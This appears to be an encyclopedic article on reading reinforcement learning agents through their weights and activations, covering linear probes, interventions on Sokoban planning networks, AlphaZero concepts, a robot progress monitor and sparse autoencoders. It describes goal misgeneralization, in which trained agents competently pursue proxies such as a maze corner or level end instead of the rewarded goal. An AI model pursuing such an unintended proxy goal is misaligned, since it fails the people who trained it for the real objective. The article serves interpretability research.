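# Weight-based and activation-based interpretability of reinforcement learning agents

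## Activations and weights in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Most such agents today are neural networks. A trained network may play very well, but nobody wrote down its strategy, which lies somewhere in millions or billions of numbers. Interpretability research tries to recover that strategy.

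Researchers can run a trained agent and record its activations, the numbers it computes in response to inputs, or they can directly inspect its weights, the numbers learned in training. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a paper on the image-and-text model CLIP, uses the usual names for these approaches, activation-based and weight-based interpretability.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose moves. The policy takes in an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each possible move. Many agents also have a value output, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present position. Training uses this estimate to judge whether a move went better or worse than expected. The value output does not pick moves, and it can track different features of the environment than the policy does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep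 Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent's policy and value output tracked different proxies for the coin.

The network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes one weighted sum of them for each of its units, and passes the results on. The multipliers in these sums are the weights. Between layers, most networks apply a simple function to each unit's sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

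Agents that look at a board or a picture mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. The numbers in such a layer form a stack of grids. One grid is a channel, with a value for each position on the board or image. A kernel is the small block of weights through which one channel influences another at nearby positions. With 3×3 kernels, the sum for square (x, y) of an output channel is

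sum over j, a and b of K[j, a, b] × X[j, x + a, y + b]

where X[j] is the j-th input channel, K[j] is the kernel that links it to the output channel, and a and b each run over −1, 0 and 1. A layer with 32 channels in and 32 out has 1,024 such kernels, or 9,216 weights, whatever the size of the board.

An activation is a number that the network computes from the current observation. In a network with memory, it also depends on earlier steps. A weight is a number set during training, and it is the same for every observation.

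In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which is complete and exact but nearly unreadable. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he likens activations to the program's state as it runs. The comparison helps show what each kind of evidence lacks. A log of a program's memory omits any branch that didn't run during logging, while the code includes every branch but doesn't mark the ones that never run.

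### One unit, read both ways

Take a single unit in an imaginary maze-playing agent:

h = ReLU(g − 2w + 3r)

Here g is 1 when the goal lies to the right and 0 otherwise, w is 1 when there is a wall immediately to the right, and r is another input that is 0 throughout play. Suppose also that in the recorded games, the goal and a wall are never both to the right at the same time.

| g | w | r | g − 2w + 3r | h | In the recorded games? |
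|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |

A researcher who has only the recorded activations finds that h equals g every time, and will naturally label the unit "goal to the right". The label fits all the recorded data but fails in the fourth row. More games from the same source would only repeat the same three rows. The weight on the wall input w must be zero or negative, because a positive weight would have made h positive in the third row, but 0, −2 and −50 all fit the recordings equally well. Testing a board with goal and wall together, where h is 0, would show only that the weight is −1 or lower.

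Someone who reads the weights can see the −2 and work out the fourth row without running anything. But they may also take r for the most important input, because its weight, 3, is the largest in the formula. In play r is always 0 and contributes nothing, which the formula doesn't show. The 3 may just be left over from the random numbers with which training began, since training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies and so doesn't change a weight whose input is always 0. If a new version of the game sets r to 1, the unit becomes strongly active even with a wall in the way.

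So activation evidence depends on which situations the researcher sampled, and interpreting weights requires separate knowledge of which inputs occur. In a deep network, that knowledge is hard to get from weights alone because r would be the output of earlier layers. The quickest way to learn whether r is ever above zero is to run the agent and measure it.

*From Weights to Concepts* lists the need for large datasets as a drawback of activation-based methods. This is less of a problem for game-playing agents because a game can generate unlimited new boards, but choosing which boards to generate is harder than generating enough of them.

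### Why weights are hard to read

The imaginary unit was easy because its inputs had names and there was only one of it. Real networks offer neither convenience.

ReLU causes the first difficulty. In an open corridor (w = 0), switching g from 0 to 1 raises h by 1, but next to a wall the same switch has no effect. The weight on g is 1 in both cases, so the weight alone does not give the influence of g. For a whole layer, let W₁ be the weights into the ReLU units and W₂ the weights out of them. For a single observation, ignoring constant terms, the layer acts as the matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. D can differ between observations. A layer of 256 units has up to 2²⁵⁶ on-off patterns, and the product W₂W₁ describes only the one in which every unit is on. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*,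 Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue that nonlinear steps of this kind obscure how weights relate inputs to outputs, and they study bilinear layers, which do not use them.

The inputs to a hidden layer are other hidden units, which also lack labels, and a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a direction that spans many units and overlaps with others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this as a hypothesis and cites work in which such mixed units arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

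In some parts of a network, the choice of individual units is arbitrary. Suppose that two hidden values p and q pass to the next layer with no ReLU in between. Replacing them with p + q and p − q, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate, would change the individual weights but leave the outputs exactly the same. The first two layers of the Sokoban agent are of this kind. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied these layers' weights together with the weights that follow, rather than trying to interpret them one by one. They then interpreted the resulting 9×9 kernels, which map the pixels of the board directly to channels whose role they had already worked out.

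These difficulties partly explain why most research works with activations. Pearce and colleagues wrote in 2024 that activation-based approaches dominated, and complained that the most popular kind describes which features are present but not how the network forms them. The balance has not shifted much since. The survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, lists three mainstream approaches: extracting features, finding circuits (groups of parts that together produce a behaviour) and translating internal states into ordinary language. All three work mostly on activations. The survey gives short passages to training networks to have few nonzero weights and to breaking weights into components.

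Work on weights has its own weakness. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that methods for breaking weights into components have mostly ignored the features the model operates on. The components may be mathematically tidy but have no clear meaning.

The survey is mainly about transformers, the architecture behind language models, and it describes large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks as limited. The choice of tools for reinforcement learning agents has been even narrower. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) observe in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* that researchers often fall back on probing or on attribution (scoring which inputs mattered), both of which yield mainly correlations. Much of the more detailed evidence comes from two small networks.

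### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training but could be anywhere during testing. In testing, the agent still navigated the mazes competently, but it went to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese.

An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that bumps into walls has a failure of capability instead. To define "acting capably" precisely, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the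 first probability is higher on average and the reward is low.

The cause resembles the missing row in the table above. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" lead to the same moves in every training maze, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position within a region of the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese in random places, but they kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. Evan Hubinger suggested the idea for the task in 2019, and researchers still use it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it with the favoured corner at the top left.

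The most closely studied network was trained on mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters (its weights, in the broad sense) and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16×16 values, or 32,768 activations for each observation of the maze.

The agent goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Using three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, they predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps along the path,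 which is odd for an agent that has to walk around walls. They conclude that the agent has more than one goal and that being near the cheese triggers one of them. The eleven-point improvement supports some dependence on context, but it leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexplained, and statistics of this kind cannot identify what inside the network switches between goals.

### The Sokoban agent

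Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. This makes Sokoban a popular test of planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses levels of 10×10 squares with walls all round the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

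*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the agent's design, which is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. "Model-free" means that the agent has no explicit model of the game with which to try out moves before making them. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer that keeps grids of numbers as memory from one moment to the next. Other numbers, called gates, scale how much of the old content stays and how much new content enters. A DRC(D, N) agent has D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move.

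The Sokoban agent is a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million parameters. An encoder turns the picture of the board into 32 channels, which feed into all three ConvLSTM layers. The layers run in order, and the output of the third goes back into the first. This cycle runs three times, which makes nine layers of computation per move. A final block of 256 units then produces the policy and the value. The weights are the same in all three runs but the activations change, so a researcher can watch the activations develop before the agent moves.

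When Taufeeque and colleagues showed the agent the opening position six extra times before letting it move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. This suggests planning, though behaviour alone cannot show what the network does with the extra time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using their own DRC(3,3), which received the board as a table of symbols instead of a picture. The two groups' findings are therefore about different networks of the same design.

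### What an explanation can offer

Claims to have explained an agent vary widely in strength. The weakest is that a researcher can use the numbers inside the network to predict what the agent will do or tell what is true of the board. The label "goal to the right" for the imaginary unit makes this possible, at least on the recorded games.

Showing that a network's internal state causally influences behaviour requires changing that state and checking that the behaviour changes to match. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, a network causally represents a plan only if a simple model can read the future moves off the network's state and altering the state changes the moves in the way the simple model implies. The second requirement matters because their readout of the agent's own future path scored 72 out of 100 for accuracy, yet using it to alter the state changed the moves as intended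 in only about 7% of attempts.

Neither of these describes the algorithm the network uses to compute the numbers in question. For the hypothetical unit, such a description would be "active when the goal is to the right, unless a wall is in the way". The weights are the natural place to look for the algorithm because they carry out the computation.

Finally, validity on new inputs is whether an explanation stays true in situations unlike those that produced it. Barez and colleagues propose five standards for judging explanations, and two of them are close to this one but don't fully cover it. Stability is whether a finding survives a change of random seed, settings or wording. Completeness is how much of a behaviour the explanation accounts for. An explanation could meet both standards and still fail on an untested kind of board. This is the difficulty with the maze agent, because "it goes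 to the cheese" was an excellent prediction only while the cheese stayed in the corner.

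## Linear probes: reading plans from activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. The researcher trains the probe and leaves the network unchanged. Probes on game-playing agents have predicted facts about the board and the agent's future moves. Further experiments are needed to show that the agent uses this information.

### How to build a probe

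The researcher chooses a concept, a rule that gives every state one of a few labels. "Is there a wall to the right?" is a concept with two labels. The researcher then runs the agent, records the activations of one layer and labels each recorded state. Some labels can be read from the board, but the researcher can only assign labels about the agent's future after the game ends.

For each label k, the probe computes a score, called a logit, from the recorded activations g:

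l_k = w_k · g

Here w_k is a list of numbers as long as g, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The logits become probabilities through

p_k = exp(l_k) / (sum over j of exp(l_j))

Training adjusts the lists w_k until the correct labels get high probabilities. The researcher then scores the probe on new games.

Researchers keep probes simple because a large classifier could learn to solve Sokoban levels by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the agent. Even a linear probe needs a baseline, so researchers train a second probe on the raw observation. If the second probe does just as well, the first has not detected anything that the network added to the observation.

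This comparison measures how accessible the information is, since no layer can contain more information about the input than the input itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a scrambled image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A network's layers can make the information in its input easier to extract, and a probe measures how far they have done so.

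### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and McGrath and colleagues probed only the network. They took many of their concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin. They recorded the network's activations on positions from 100,000 human games, then trained a probe for every concept at each of 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

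McGrath and colleagues measured success on numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes could barely read Stockfish's overall score for a position early in training, but after 64,000 training steps, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer. Probes for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other concepts, including the overall balance of threats, were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones, so probing only the last layer would have missed them.

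McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where it rated White too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search plays the exchange out. So the probe had apparently found something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only correlation and that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it.

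Probing also finds only the concepts a researcher thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for chess concepts without preset labels and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

### A plan stored square by square

Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether a Sokoban network plans. Their network, which is separate from the Sokoban agent, trained for 250 million moves on 8×8 boards and then solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

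A move in Sokoban affects only nearby squares, so they guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. They chose two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter a square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square

Both have five labels: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. Once the agent has entered a square, that square's label refers to the agent's next visit, or is NEVER if the agent won't return.

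Each layer's memory, called the cell state, holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A 1×1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square, so it has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters. A 3×3 probe also uses the numbers at the eight surrounding squares, so it has 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000, repeating the training from five random starting points.

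They scored the probes by macro F1. For any one label, precision is the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the five labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Plain accuracy would be high even for a probe that always predicted NEVER, because the agent never returns to most squares. When predicting the agent's movements, the 1×1 probe on the raw board had an F1 of 0.90 for NEVER but 0 for UP, DOWN and LEFT, so its macro F1 was only 0.23.

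| Concept | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters from | 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent enters from | 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box leaves towards | 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box leaves towards | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1×1 comparison favors the network probes because a 1×1 probe on the raw board receives only the content of a single square, such as "wall" or "box", and must give the same answer for every square with that content. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. The extra squares help the raw-board probe far more than they help the network probes, which suggests that the network stores information about a square's future at that square. Probes of 5×5 and 7×7 squares showed the same pattern.

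Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, then up, then right. They trained probes on a layer's whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters each but did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The researchers concluded that the network does not plan in this way, but the result shows only that no such list is stored in a form that a linear probe can read.

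### Watching a plan form

The network makes three passes, called ticks, before each move. Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and drew the decoded plan as arrows on the board to watch it change. In many of their examples, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some, the decoded plan first routes two boxes to the same target, then a few ticks later routes one of the boxes to a different target.

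Other examples came from levels unlike any in training. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, a new route appeared in the decoded plan. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five games shown and kept the longer route in the other two. Routes from boxes to targets formed even on boards without the agent, although in some of these the finished plan later disappeared. These are selected examples of what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

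Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 of the decoded plans rose over those ticks in all three layers. They describe this as the plan improving, but the score measures agreement with what the agent went on to do, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it. The rise shows that the network was settling on its later course of action. A separate test is needed to show that the extra time leads to better decisions.

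In a set of trap levels, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is expected if the plan has to spread back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

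The decoded plans and the benefit from extra time also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five extra steps. How well the probes decoded plans was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved. That fits their account, but it is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because many things improve together early in training.

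### Writing a plan into the network

The better evidence comes from changing the activations. To make the network represent label k at square (x, y), Bush and colleagues added the probe's own list of numbers to the cell state there:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding w_k to g always raises the probe's logit for k, because w_k · (g + w_k) = l_k + w_k · w_k, and the last term is positive. The intervention should therefore be judged by what the agent does next, not by the new probe reading at that square.

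They built two sets of 200 levels, each consisting of 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the NEVER list to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction list to the first square of the long route until the agent had used it. They counted a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with lists from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

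| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better in every row, but the random probes' results varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Apparently an arbitrary disturbance on the short path can be enough to turn the agent away from it. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where random probes almost never worked.

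Multiplying the added lists by a small factor changed little. A large factor lowered the success rate, probably because the activations became unlike any that the network normally produces. Leaving out the NEVER lists also reduced success, more so for the agent's paths than for box routes.

An intervention that makes an agent take a longer route might work only by damaging the agent. Bush and colleagues therefore also used 200 trap levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding a direction list at the mouth of the corridor, or at the box beside it, let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, which damage is unlikely to explain. The results depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the agent's path into the corridor worked well, but marking the box's route worked no better than adding random lists.

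### From "decodable" to "used"

A network may not use a plan that a probe can read from its activations. Work on language models had given reasons to suspect this well before anyone probed Sokoban agents. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on a task that required a certain linguistic feature with models trained on a version that didn't. Probes found the feature about equally well in both.

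A probe can also score highly because of what it learns in its own training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this called a control task, in which the researcher assigns arbitrary labels that a probe can match only by memorising them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that probes often do well on such labels too. It proposes removing the property from the activations and testing whether the model's behaviour gets worse. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the results showed that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match the property's importance to the task.

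*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations affect a model's output. It examined image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that correspond to the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes found little information about the count in them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

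Bush and colleagues saw something similar in agents, where the best place to read a plan was not always the best place to alter it. When they repeated their experiments on a Sokoban network with 24 blocks and no memory, changing the first block's activations was very effective, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. In a DRC network with nine layers and one tick per move, changing box routes worked far better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

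The controls in the main Sokoban experiment address different objections. The raw-board probes make it unlikely that the probe itself computes the plan from the squares it receives, and its 160 parameters leave little room for memorisation. The network could still compute the plan without using it, but the interventions rule this out, at least for the layers and levels tested, because changing the stored directions changed the route. Disturbing the activations by the same amount with random lists was usually not enough to do this, so the direction of the change matters.

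Some doubt remains about exactly what the added list represents. If the network stores something that nearly always goes with "a box will leave this square to the right", the probe's list will contain that too. McGrath and colleagues raised this difficulty for chess, where changing whether a player can capture the queen also changes other things about the position. Changing the activations directly may produce a state that never occurs in play. The Sokoban results show that the lists act as directions in a plan would, but it is harder to show that they contain nothing else.

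### Monitoring a robot

A correlation is enough for some purposes. A signal that appears when something is wrong is a useful warning even if it has no influence on the machine. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a warning for π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They had fine-tuned the model on recorded demonstrations, so it learned by imitation rather than from reward.

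Their probe, trained on 300 successful demonstrations in simulation, predicts the fraction of a task that remains. They compare this prediction with the fraction that should remain at that time, and raise an alarm when the robot is too far behind. In 600 simulated runs, a randomly chosen failure received a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success about 91% of the time. A competing monitor that also learned from 300 failed runs reached 93%. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probe caught 64% of failures, on average 60% of the way through the run. Results varied across tasks on a real arm, with only 20 test runs for each. On the same kind of measure, applied to single moments, the probe scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where guessing would score 0.5.

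*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), by the same group, tests what a progress probe responds to. One probe predicted progress accurately (r² = 0.95), but its prediction barely changed when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction and kept the images the same. It had relied on the images and ignored the task. Training with altered instructions corrected this but lowered r² to 0.33. The researchers then tried to push the model ahead in its task by adding a probe's vector to an early layer. This changed the probe's reading in that layer but not in any later one, and the robot's actions did not shift towards those of a later stage. The result shows that a probe can monitor progress well and still be useless for controlling the model, but it leaves open whether the model uses progress in some other form.

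*SleepWalking* (2026) probed a humanoid robot trained by reinforcement learning to walk without cameras, and found that quantities such as the robot's own motion were easy to read from one layer. This was expected, because training had included a second network that learned to reconstruct those quantities from the same layer. A high probe score can therefore result from how designers trained an agent, which is worth checking before treating the score as a discovery.

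### Why a probe cannot show how the plan is computed

The weights in w_k belong to the probe, not the agent. They show which combination of activations goes with a label, but not which earlier activations produced that combination or what rule they followed. Bush and colleagues inferred that the agent searches from both ends because the decoded routes grow from both boxes and targets. They presented this as a qualitative finding, and different rules could produce the same sequence of decoded routes. When a route disappears after running into a wall, the decoded arrows show that it has gone, but not how information about the wall spread back along the route.

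A probe's output is also limited to the labels the researcher chose. Bush and colleagues' labels describe the next visit to a square, so they have no separate label for anything the network stores there about a later visit. The probe merges 32 channels into five scores, which hides any differences in the channels' roles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels in their own network already carried the information the probes had been combining. The rule that turns the plan at one tick into the plan at the next must lie in the kernels between those channels, which a probe does not examine.

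## Finding features in activations without choosing them first

Bush and colleagues guessed correctly what to probe a Sokoban network for, but training by reward doesn't require a network to represent its environment in categories that people would think of. Other methods start from the recorded activations alone. They look for directions (fixed weighted combinations of channels or units) that together account for most of a layer's activity. The researcher then tries to work out what each direction responds to.

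### Factorising attributions in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this approach with an agent that plays CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent has no memory and receives one 64×64 image at a time, which it passes through five convolutional layers. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value output is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level.

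They wanted to know which activations in the third layer raised or lowered that estimate. Scores of this kind are attributions. A simple attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. This goes wrong when the gradient varies. Suppose the value is ReLU(a − 1) and the activation a is 3. The gradient at 3 is 1, so a gets a score of 3, although the value is only 2. Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues used, averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

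attribution = A × (average of ∇F(αA) as α goes from 0 to 1)

Here A is the layer's activations, F is the rest of the network up to the value output, and the multiplication is entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 after that, so the average is 2/3 and the score is 2. The scores for an observation add up to F(A) − F(0), so they divide the value estimate, minus the baseline F(0), among the activations.

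The layer has 32 channels, which makes 32 grids of scores per observation. To reduce these to a few features, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. They took a few thousand observations and arranged the attributions in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. The method finds two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to M:

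M ≈ SH

Each row of H is a feature, defined as a weighted combination of channels, and S contains the strength of each feature at each position. M can't have negative entries either, so the positive and negative parts of the attributions go in separate rows.

Each feature was labelled by looking at the patches of the game image where it was strongest. Four features from one factorisation corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Factorising activations also gave recognisable objects, but a small set of features was more useful when it came from attributions, which reflect whether a response affects the value estimate. Most features were close to single channels, so the method was largely selecting the channels that mattered.

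The features helped explain individual errors. At one point, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

### Varied levels and clearer features

Hilton and colleagues found recognisable features mainly in the third layer, which detects objects. CoinRun also randomises its game levels by rearranging objects, while the artwork and rules stay much the same. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or rules, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

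To test it, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged whether each agent's features consistently picked out the same objects and had sensible attributions. The table averages the results over both agents and, for the feature judgments, over both researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
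|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong but the scoring was rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. They still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it holds, an agent trained on a narrow set of situations, where misgeneralization is a particular worry, will also be harder to interpret.

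### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation of this kind gives at most a few dozen features, too few if the network has packed more features into a layer than the layer has channels. A sparse autoencoder allows for that. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few features from a long learned set. Its encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where f has one number per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations:

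x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d_i is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training on recorded activations minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the balance. Each d_i has a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i. A common variant has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest numbers in f.

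Since none of this refers to the game, the researcher labels each feature afterwards by looking at the observations where it is strongest, proposing a label and checking it on new data. Subtracting the feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from the activations shows how the agent behaves without it.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained an autoencoder with k = 8 on the last ConvLSTM layer of the Sokoban agent. Some features were active when the agent was about to move in a particular direction. They then noticed that single channels carried the same information. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for predicting each move.

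| Move | Single channel | Autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Down | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

The autoencoder did worst on every move, mostly because its features missed cases. Three other interpretable features were also already present as channels. This is less surprising in a ConvLSTM than in other networks, because its gates act on each channel separately, which favors keeping features in separate channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* also reports that autoencoders learned the same encoding the channels already had in a maze agent with several targets.

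The autoencoder was still useful because it led Taufeeque and colleagues to discover that the layer represents the next move. The agent's final block accepts only 10×10 boards, so they replaced it with a readout of next-move probes that had just seven adjustable numbers. The altered agent solved 59 of 480 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless judged that probes and autoencoders were not enough to recover the agent's algorithm. The probes had shown that the network holds a plan and acts on it. But they could not find several plans held at once, or anything like a value for each plan, which would have been evidence that the network compares alternatives. The next-move features describe the end of the computation, not how the network got there. They expected circuit analysis to reveal more. Their judgment of autoencoders is based on one autoencoder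 in one layer, so it is weak evidence about the method in general.

### Autoencoders on other agents

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 small networks to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and trained an autoencoder for each. The autoencoders had 2,048 features for a layer of 512 units, with k = 50. Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in 2,500 games. Seventeen of the 24 autoencoders used fewer features than the layer had units.

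One live feature that DuPlessie examined lacked a clear meaning, which it should have had if the layer simply held few features. In some frames it promoted moving up and right towards a power-up, and in others moving right, possibly towards a ghost the agent could eat. The autoencoder merged these two behaviours into one feature even though it had plenty of unused features. The link to performance in the paper's title is modest. Networks with a middling number of live features tended to score best, but a curve fitted to the 24 points explained only a third of the variation in scores.

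*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. It learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. A typical strategy was to try one rule and switch if the game rejected the move. One autoencoder feature was active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that only one of the rules allows.

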